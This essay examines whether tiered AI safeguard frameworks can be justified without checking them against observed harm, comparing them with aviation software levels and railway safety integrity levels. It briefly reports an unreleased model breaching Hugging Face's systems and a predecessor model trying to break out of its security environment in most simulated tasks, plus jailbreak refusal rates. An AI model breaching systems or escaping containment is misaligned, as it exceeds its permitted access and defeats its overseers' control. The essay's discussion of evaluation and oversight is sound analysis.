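# Whether tiered AI safeguard regimes can be justified without outcome calibration

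## What a safeguard tier claims and what calibration would test

A safeguard tier is a level in a ranked scheme that assigns a set of safeguards to each stated degree of capability or risk. Engineers have used such schemes for decades to decide how carefully to build railway signalling, shutdown systems for chemical plants and aircraft software. AI companies adopted them in 2023. A developer tests what a new model can do, decides which level it has reached, and applies that level's protections, such as filters against dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). The law has begun to rely on these schemes too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3, exists to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice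 for general-purpose AI.

Nobody has yet checked the AI safeguard tiers against the harm that followed their use. Whether the tiers can be justified without that check depends first on what people claim when they assign one.

### The parts of a tier

A tier has a trigger, which determines when it applies, and a set of safeguards that the developer must then apply. It also rests on a claim about risk, often left implicit, that these safeguards make a system that has met the trigger safe enough, or at least safer than it would be under the safeguards of the tier below.

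All three appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version. The trigger was a "capability threshold", the model ability at which the policy required stronger safeguards. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that threshold needed the tier of safeguards Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which protects against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. The claim was that these safeguards would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels". If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it committed to treating the model as having crossed it.

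Engineering standards put numbers on the claim. They use integrity levels, grades that set how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function, and the best-known are the safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates, which Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, a talk to a conference of safety engineers, set out for two kinds of use:

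| Level | Rarely used function: probability of failing when needed | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A valve that must close if a tank overheats belongs in the middle column, since it may go years without being needed. A controller that runs all day belongs in the right column, where SIL 4 means one dangerous failure in 11,000 to 114,000 years of running. The trigger is a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how much the function has to reduce the risk. For software, the safeguards are methods of development and checking, and the standard recommends the stronger methods more highly at the higher levels. Thomas pointed out that this arrangement assumes the recommended methods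 lead to fewer failures and cost too much to use at the lower levels, and he doubted both assumptions.

The level assigned to aircraft software depends on the worst effect its failure could have. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains how the DO-178B guidelines and their successor, DO-178C, fit into the certification of a whole aircraft. Regulators set a tolerable probability for each class of failure, and the guidelines set a number of objectives for each software level. An objective is a piece of work, such as a review, a kind of test, a plan, or a record that traces each requirement to the code.

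| Software level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerable probability per flight-hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 |

The tolerable probability falls a hundredfold from Level B to Level A, while DO-178C adds two objectives. The count understates the difference, because Level A also requires people outside the development team to do more of the work, and one of the added objectives is a demanding form of testing. Even so, there is no way to calculate Level A's 10⁻⁹ from its 71 objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, the higher levels require more of them, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

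The 10⁻⁹ figure itself has a better empirical basis. One derivation that Rushby gives starts from the accident record of the generation of aircraft before software became widespread. Those aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. So the regulators based their target at least roughly on observed harm, but the older aircraft's accident record could not show whether a given list of objectives meets that target.

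### The current AI frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, known and novel. Another covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the last covers systems that could automate the work of top research teams. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. Anthropic now uses the AI Safety Levels only as names for the protections on existing models. For future models, it asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of protections. At the lowest weapons threshold, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model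 or stealing its weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of company leaders judges whether they do and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

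Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and the latest version listed on its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1. That version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and adds Tracked Capability Levels for lesser ones. Many of the levels depend on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from access to an AI model. Google will release a model that has reached a level if the evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It may consider how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were, and incidents after release can reopen the assessment. These provisions come closer to making room for outcome data than anything in the other companies' thresholds.

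Google and Anthropic both use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for the security of model weights. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, are each defined by the strength of the attacker that the defences should withstand. Google recommends a reinforced SL2 for models that give serious uplift with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Anthropic expects that novel weapons capabilities would call for security roughly in line with SL4. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, which RAND did not offer as a complete standard. The levels do not include an estimate of how often someone will get in despite the defences.

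None of the three companies attaches a target rate of harm to its thresholds or to its test of acceptable risk. OpenAI does quantify the size of harms. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In the second document, OpenAI also says it estimates the probability of harm for most of its risk categories and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it does not say what probability would be too high, whereas aircraft regulators publish figures for both the severity and the frequency of harm.

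### Order, sufficiency and magnitude

People who defend a tier may be defending any of three claims, and each needs different data.

*Order* is the claim that a higher tier reduces risk more than a lower one. To test it, a developer would put each tier's safeguards on the same model, with comparable users, and count the harm under each. Comparing harm from the models already in each tier would not test the claim, because the higher-tier models are more dangerous to begin with and could cause more harm even with far better safeguards.

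*Sufficiency* is the claim that a tier keeps risk acceptable. To establish this, the developer must name a limit in advance and then observe enough use to show that the true rate of harm is below it. Without a limit, no data could count against the claim. Data alone cannot determine the limit, which depends on the system's benefits and on who bears the risk.

*Magnitude* is the claim that a tier achieves a stated rate. The SIL bands make this kind of claim. Testing it requires an agreed definition of harm, a known amount of exposure (hours, uses or users), and enough exposure to show that the rate falls within the band. For the most demanding bands, that much exposure cannot be accumulated before a system enters service. Thomas estimated that even enormous amounts of testing would be unlikely to demonstrate a rate better than 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is ten times the highest rate that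 the weakest SIL band allows for continuous use.

The claims require progressively more evidence, but a more demanding claim does not always imply the less demanding ones. Two tiers could both keep risk acceptable even if the higher one adds no protection, and a tier could match its stated rate even if that rate is too high.

A recent decision shows how these claims differ in practice. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company's Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for that level and required it to halt development until it had specified some. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its protections, and concluded that they sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days after the announcement (*Safety overview*,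 2026).

The published evidence came from tests. On a set of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions) for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These results are good reasons to think that Astra's own restraint is stronger than its predecessor's, but they only rank the two, and the two are different models. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Whether they are depends on how much the other layers (classifiers, monitoring, limits on access) catch of what the model lets through, and on how many capable attackers keep trying. OpenAI named no rate of harm that would have counted against release.

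### Outcome calibration

Outcome calibration means checking a tier's claim against harm or failure observed in use, and adjusting the tier to match what is observed. Suppose a developer runs two chatbots, a weaker model with Tier 2 safeguards and a stronger one with Tier 3, and counts the confirmed frauds that people commit with their help over a year. For a random sample of users, the developer also runs the stronger model with only Tier 2 safeguards.

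| Model | Safeguards | Users | Frauds | Frauds per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Tier 2 | 40 million | 80 | 2 |
| Stronger | Tier 3 | 10 million | 30 | 3 |
| Stronger | Tier 2 (trial) | 2 million | 24 | 12 |

In the trial, Tier 3 cuts fraud on the same model from 12 per million to 3, so the claim of order holds, even though the first two rows make Tier 3 look worse than Tier 2. Suppose the developer had announced beforehand that it would accept up to 5 frauds per million. Thirty cases among 10 million users put the true rate between about 2 and 4.3 per million, with 95% confidence, so the claim of sufficiency also holds. But if the developer had also advertised Tier 3 as keeping fraud between 0.1 and 1 per million, that claim of magnitude would be false. Calibration would then require the developer to strengthen the safeguards until the rate falls below 1 per million or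 restate what Tier 3 achieves, not just publish the measured outcomes.

Such a table would be mostly empty for the harms that AI tiers address. Catastrophes are rare, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its safeguards guard against harms that have never happened, so a record of zero harms could not distinguish an excellent tier from a useless one. Attackers also adapt, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's, and Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against them for this reason. Models in different tiers also differ in more than their safeguards. At launch, OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, so its users differed from those of earlier models. The company had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, which leaves little time to observe any one set of them. The trial in the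 third row would resolve much of this. A developer might barely be able to justify running it for fraud, but nobody would give a random sample of the public a weakly guarded model that could help make a biological weapon.

Defenders of tiers hold that a scheme can earn trust without outcome data, through accumulated experience, knowledge of how the safeguards work and expert scrutiny. Rushby credits standards-based certification with a solid "floor" that makes systems very likely to be adequately safe. Critics reply that levels do damage when nobody can verify the claims attached to them. Thomas argues that impossible targets shift developers' attention from achieving safety to satisfying the standard, and that the levels should be dropped. A middle position is that tiers are a fair basis for demanding safeguards before any harm data exist, provided the people who run them treat them as provisional,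 track measures that fall short of actual harm, and reassess a system when early use contradicts the assumptions behind its approval.

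## What integrity levels in aviation and railways show

People can defend AI tiers that lack outcome data by citing aviation and railways. Committees of engineers chose the integrity levels in both fields by expert opinion, and nobody calibrated the levels before they came into force, yet flying and rail travel are very safe. Defenders can argue that if regulators were right to rely on those levels, they could be right to rely on AI tiers too. That follows only if the levels helped make flying and rail travel safe, and if AI resembles aircraft and trains in whatever made the levels work.

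### The record of aircraft software

Rushby argued for DO-178B in 2011 by pointing out that investigators had not blamed a software error for any crash in passenger service, at least among airlines that fly to North American and Western European standards. Software had also prevented crashes. Disoriented pilots flying working aircraft into the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and warning systems that depend on software have largely ended these accidents.

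*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that the record was still intact three years later, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. Daniels, a British engineer who works on safety-critical software, found this comforting but also surprising. DO-178B was 22 years old, and he knew of no public data on the defect rate of Level A software or on the value of any single objective. Because nobody knew which steps mattered, he worried that companies trying to cut costs would drop an important one.

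He proposed an experiment to find out. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally Level A. Recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage would show what each level's checking adds. The experiment would test the claim of order for defects, but it could not show how many of those defects would ever have hurt anyone.

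A record without crashes also doesn't show that catastrophic failures are as rare as regulators want, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby pointed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents involving software. The software had run for far less than a billion hours, so he thought the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software might be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. None of those failures destroyed an aircraft, so they do not prove that Level A misses its target. But they raise the possibility that something other than DO-178B keeps software failures from causing crashes.

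Pilots are one possible reason for the count of zero crashes. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 near Perth that pitched out of control when a unit supplying its flight data failed. The pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. The count therefore measures the software and the crew together. Daniels also thought crews were becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

### Comparing Level A with Level B

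The strongest published evidence against the levels comes from *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), by Andy German, an engineer at the British defence company QinetiQ, in the defence software journal CrossTalk. The paper reports results from static analysis, which examines code without running it, on military aircraft systems. These ranged from flight controls to anti-skid brakes and from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. Level A demands extra testing to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, but German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between the two levels. About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

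If the comparison were sound, it would count against the claim of order, since the higher level would cost more without making the code any cleaner. Daniels repeated the finding without objection in 2014, but he had contested it elsewhere. He knew the analysis firsthand, having led one of the teams that did it in about 1996, on software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft.

He set out his objections on an engineers' mailing list, in *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019). The analysts worked while the software was still in development and most of it had not yet gone through DO-178B verification, so much of the Level A code had not yet had the checking meant to improve it. They recorded seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Thomas, the critic of integrity levels, replied that German's article had misled him.

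Some of the code may have been through full verification, as Daniels conceded to another engineer, but German's article does not separate that code from the rest. It also does not compare the levels on the 1% of anomalies that mattered for safety. The finding is therefore very weak evidence about finished Level A software, and there is no good public evidence for or against the claim of order.

The worst program in German's data, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines of code, gives the levels some unexpected support. Daniels, who analysed it himself, learned that its supplier had never built safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer responsible for certification rejected the program, and another company supplied a replacement. In this case the certification process kept the program off an aircraft, whether or not Level A's particular list of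 objectives was the right one.

Anomaly rates in German's data also differed widely between programming languages. The one program written in SPARK, a language designed for high-integrity software, had 4 anomalies per thousand lines. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, asked whether the language was better or the programmers were. Any comparison of integrity levels has the same problem, because a company may well put its best engineers on Level A work.

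### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby's paper and Daniels's first paper came out before two crashes that badly damaged aviation's reputation. On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157, as Daniels (2020) recounts in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*.

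Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which tilted the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a limit. AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. If the sensor stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose did not change the reading, so MCAS lowered the nose again and again until it could go no further.

The software had met its requirements. In a mailing-list discussion, *Correctness by Construction* (Daniels, 2020), Daniels maintained that no passenger aircraft had yet been lost because software broke its requirements, but that several fatal accidents had happened because software met requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. Such accidents include the MAX crashes and the 1993 accident in Warsaw, in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway. In 2011, Rushby had likewise traced essentially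 all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors.

The precedent, read narrowly, still holds after the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The DO-178B objectives aim to make code match its requirements, and the code on these aircraft did. But passengers need the whole arrangement to be sufficient, including the analysis that decides what the software should do and how dangerous its failure would be, and that analysis failed.

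It failed partly by putting MCAS in the wrong tier. Boeing rated the function Level C, two levels below the top, because it was meant to move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees, a limit that Boeing later raised to 2.5. According to Daniels, the company overlooked that a malfunctioning MCAS could move the surface repeatedly, without any limit. As far as he could tell, the only check on the requirement was a simulator session in which pilots counteracted a single 2.5-degree movement, and nobody simulated a failed sensor. A contributor to the same discussion observed that the Level C rating depended on pilot recovery, which proved fragile, and knew of no rule that required Boeing to reconsider the level for that reason.

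Level A would have added more checks that the code met its requirements, which would not have helped, but the right classification would still have changed a great deal. Daniels believes that once the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted Level C, it paid MCAS much less attention. US rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had recognised MCAS as potentially catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. Similarly, under AI frameworks, a model that a developer's tests wrongly place below a threshold never receives the safeguards of the tier above, however good they are.

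### Counting failures on the railways

Railway engineers have made at least one serious attempt to check their top level, SIL 4, after the fact. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019), a retired signalling engineer, set out to estimate whether signalling equipment built to SIL 4 achieves the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour that go with that level. He recalls that the link between the level and the number began as the opinion of the experts who wrote the standards. They could not calculate the failure rate that a set of development methods would achieve, and the railways had too little of the equipment to measure it. For software, the European railway standard prescribes the same methods at SIL 1 as at SIL 2, and the same at SIL 3 as at SIL 4, so it gives no reason to expect SIL 4 software to fail less often than SIL 3 software.

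Short first added up the running time of SIL 4 equipment and got 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment-hours. He found usable figures for four makes of interlocking (the system that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes), which had run for a combined 4.1 × 10⁸ hours. The on-board units of Europe's train control system added 3 × 10⁸ hours. Short had cut the raw total for these units to a third because trains do not run all day and the source counted units under contract.

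He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment, and he trusted that zero because railway accidents attract so much attention. A rate of exactly zero would be absurdly optimistic, so he proceeded as if one accident had occurred:

1 ÷ (7.1 × 10⁸ hours) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour

That looks like SIL 4 performance, but SIL bands are based on the rate of dangerous failures, most of which do not lead to an accident. When a signal wrongly shows green, no other train may be nearby, or a driver may see the danger in time. Short needed to know how many dangerous failures occur for each accident, and the railways publish almost nothing on this. The European Union Agency for Railways reported just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but did not separate electronic equipment from the rest.

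Short therefore borrowed a ratio from a different kind of event, trains passing red signals. Between 1992 and 2001, trains in Great Britain did this in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted over the whole period, or one for every 500 events. He allowed for anything from 100 to 1,000 failures per accident and rounded his accident rate down to 10⁻⁹. This gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the band for SIL 2.

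Short then estimated what fuller data might show. He assumed that the uncounted interlockings would double the total for interlockings, and that for each interlocking there were 25 trackside control units and 25 axle counters, which detect trains. With 500 failures per accident, the rate falls to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this a conjecture, and he assumed more than 98% of the hours in it.

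Assuming a single accident is also less cautious than it sounds, because it gives an upper limit on the accident rate with only 63% confidence. If the true rate were one accident per 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. The limit at the more usual 95% confidence is about three times as high.

| | Equipment Short counted | With his guesses for the rest |
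|---|---|---|
| Equipment-hours | 7.1 × 10⁸ | about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Accidents per hour, assuming one | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Dangerous failures per hour, at 500 per accident | 7 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (edge of SIL 4) |
| The same at 95% confidence | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, and they do not show that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 1 or SIL 2 equipment. The borrowed ratio may also be too pessimistic. A driver who sees a false green has no reason to brake, whereas a driver who passes a red signal has at least been shown a warning. If false greens are therefore more likely to end in an accident, fewer of them occur per accident, and the failure rate implied by the accident record is lower.

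Short had heard first-hand of only two or three unsafe failures, one of them before the equipment entered service. He did not use that count, because companies keep their failure records private and a false green may go unnoticed when no train is approaching. The magnitude claim for SIL 4 remains unproven despite three decades of use with no known accident. The railways probably have enough experience to settle it, but the records have not been published.

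Some of the interlockings in Short's count are older than the European standards. He reasonably includes them because the standards codified what good engineers were already doing, but this means that part of the safety record is due to that practice rather than to the integrity levels.

### Whether the standards caused the safety

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway apply this doubt to safety standards in general. They had organised a workshop on how to find out whether such standards work. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment on the public, and that without a plan for collecting data, the experiment may never show whether the standard works.

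They find the argument from a good safety record unconvincing. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe systems, so the good record may be due to their care rather than the standard. Several people at the workshop believed that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. No one has properly measured how closely compliance correlates with safety. Serious failures are rare, the standards have gone through several versions, and stories of lenient assessors suggest that the same standard can be applied differently. Even a standard that worked for past systems might not work for more complex or more autonomous ones.

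These objections weaken the precedent but don't refute it. Graydon and Holloway conclude that too little is known to call a standard either effective or ineffective at bounding risk. They also describe ways a standard could help even if its requirements have no precise relation to failure rates. It could teach good practice, deter incompetent companies from entering the business, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. The rejected C-130J program is an example of that leverage. An AI tier could be useful in the same way if someone outside the company had the power to refuse a model. But this would only justify having some demanding standard, and would give little reason to choose a particular number of tiers or set of boundaries.

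At the workshop, the safety researcher John McDermid proposed a study to test whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. This is the obvious question about a tiered scheme, but the study was still only a proposal in 2014.

### Learning from failures in service

Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that experience explains aviation's safety. Like Thomas, Downer starts from the point that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Engineers get around this on paper with redundancy. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But real parts are not fully independent. One cause can stop both engines, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. Tests also have gaps. For example,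 regulators fire freshly killed birds into running engines, but experts still dispute which birds to use, how many, and at what speed.

Predictions of extreme reliability for jetliners have mostly come true, as years of service by thousands of near-identical aircraft have shown, even though this reasoning implies that they should fail. Downer's explanation is that regulators really base their predictions on how earlier aircraft performed, although their paperwork suggests that they derive them from tests and calculations. Once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old.

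Two habits of the industry make this possible, according to *The Aviation Paradox*. Manufacturers change designs slowly, and adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also study their failures closely. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because of cracks that started at the corners of their square windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Slow change keeps such lessons useful, because they apply only to later aircraft built in much the same way.

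Downer uses Concorde as an example of what happens without that continuity. It flew at over twice the speed of today's jetliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. It made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million for the Boeing 737, and had one fatal crash. Downer calculates that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional jets. But one crash is weak evidence for that, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 110 crashes per million flights. A rate at the low end would be quite ordinary for a jetliner.

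Graydon and Holloway's objection also applies to Downer, because aviation did many sensible things at once and its record alone cannot establish which of them mattered most. But Downer's account includes a mechanism, which the list of objectives lacks, and Rushby, who is friendlier to the standards, also puts learning from accidents first among his reasons for the good record. If they are right, the precedent gives little support for tiers without feedback, because aviation had plenty of feedback.

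Engineers used accidents to correct designs, requirements and sometimes guidelines, but this feedback was not outcome calibration in the strict sense. There is no sign that anyone measured the failure rate of Level B software and adjusted the boundary between Levels A and B accordingly. Aviation therefore offers some support for tiers with uncalibrated boundaries, provided there is also a strong system for learning from failure.

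The response to the 737 MAX shows that system working, but only after two fatal crashes. Regulators began with MCAS and soon widened their inquiry to the whole flight control system, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*. In 2020 the US Congress limited how far manufacturers could certify their own safety-critical systems. Downer himself worries that the underlying habits are eroding. He wrote *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. He argues that regulators cannot fully write those habits into rules, because somebody always has to judge whether a change is minor or a part is critical.

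### Which conditions hold for AI

Governments could recreate independent certification for AI more easily than the other conditions, although certification in aviation is less independent than its reputation suggests. The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' own engineers, whom it approves. Rushby saw advantages in this because those engineers know their systems well and add to the number of people available for oversight. After the crashes, an international panel found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that staff doing delegated work had come under "undue pressures" (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws the lesson that companies under commercial pressure should not certify themselves. Under the AI frameworks, the developer usually writes the thresholds,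 runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, which gives it more control than the FAA delegated to manufacturers.

AI has only a partial system for investigating accidents. Aviation separates the airlines that operate aircraft, the regulators that approve them and the bodies that investigate crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It cites a proposal to apply the same principles to incident reporting under the EU's AI Act, including a rule that separates reports from legal liability. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after one of its models breached Hugging Face. This resembles the learning that Downer describes, except that OpenAI itself decides what to learn from the incident.

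Even good investigators would have trouble seeing some of the harm from AI. Short could rely on a count of zero railway accidents because a train crash is hard to miss. A fraudster who used a chatbot may never be caught, and if he is, the police may never learn about the chatbot. Learning from disasters was also more tolerable in aviation, because each one destroyed a single aircraft. The highest AI tiers are meant to prevent events that could kill thousands, so developers will have to learn mainly from smaller failures.

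AI does not meet the condition of slow change at all. Aircraft generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, and DO-178B served for two decades before its successor appeared. Google went from the first version of its framework to version 3.1 in about two years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that AI capability changes so fast that the target of a pre-release audit keeps moving. Experts also agree less about what to measure in AI than in aircraft. Developers could choose to change their models more slowly, as aircraft makers did despite strong commercial reasons to hurry. Until they do, a clean record for last year's model is little evidence that this year's is safe, just as the safety of other jets was little evidence that Concorde was safe.

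The last condition is the absence of an adversary, and whether AI meets it depends on the harm. Hazards such as bird strikes and interlocking faults do not adapt to engineers' defences. Graydon and Holloway note that safety standards have traditionally left out security, though they warn that a car radio connected to the engine controls can give an attacker a way to reach the brakes. Some AI harms are ordinary accidents, such as a model giving a patient the wrong dose, and aviation is a reasonable guide to those. It is a much poorer guide to the weapons and cyberattack thresholds, where the safeguards have to hold against attackers who adapt.

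## Inferring reliability from assurance and failure-free operation

Aviation regulators accept a completed list of objectives as grounds for expecting an extremely low failure rate. Rushby called this a conundrum in 2011. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offered a solution. Its theory connects assurance (the reviews, tests and analyses done before a system enters service) to later performance without needing a history of failures. If the theory also held for AI safeguards, a developer could defend a tier with numbers before any harm had occurred.

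### The limit of testing alone

Suppose a system has the same chance q of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n successes, an assessor can reject, with 95% confidence, any q that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 trials. The same rule applies to operating hours. To support the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them.

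Two papers made this point in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. According to one such model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from an experimental program to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

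Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that each kind had limits and that even a combination often fell several orders of magnitude short. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observed that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted.

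Less extreme targets can be out of reach too. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. If its developer could justify 90% confidence beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than American drivers, it would need only 69 million. Justified prior knowledge can therefore replace a good deal of testing.

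### Freedom from faults

Rushby and colleagues observe that reviewers of a finished safety-critical program do not expect to find faults in it, and would distrust the whole development if they found many. The value of their review must therefore be the confidence it gives. The theory treats this as confidence that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question.

Let p be the probability that the software has no such fault, and let q be its chance of failing on each demand if it does have one. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to work, such as a flight. Fault-free software survives every demand, and faulty software survives n independent demands with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

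chance of surviving n demands = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the total never falls below p. If p = 0.9 and q = 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure on the first demand is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance of surviving 10,000 demands is 90%. A system known to fail once in 10,000 demands on average has the same chance of failure on the first demand, but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000.

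This fits the goal stated in aviation rules, that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. A p above 0.99 might meet that goal, however many flights the aircraft make. On this reading, the extra objectives at Level A make it more likely that the failure rate is zero, rather than lowering it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. The claim of order then means that a higher tier has a higher p.

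A related argument shows why p deserves the attention. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), the assessors of a new system are 99% sure that it fails at most once in 10⁹ demands. If they are wrong, they trust only that it fails at most once in 1,000. The risk they should accept for the next demand is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

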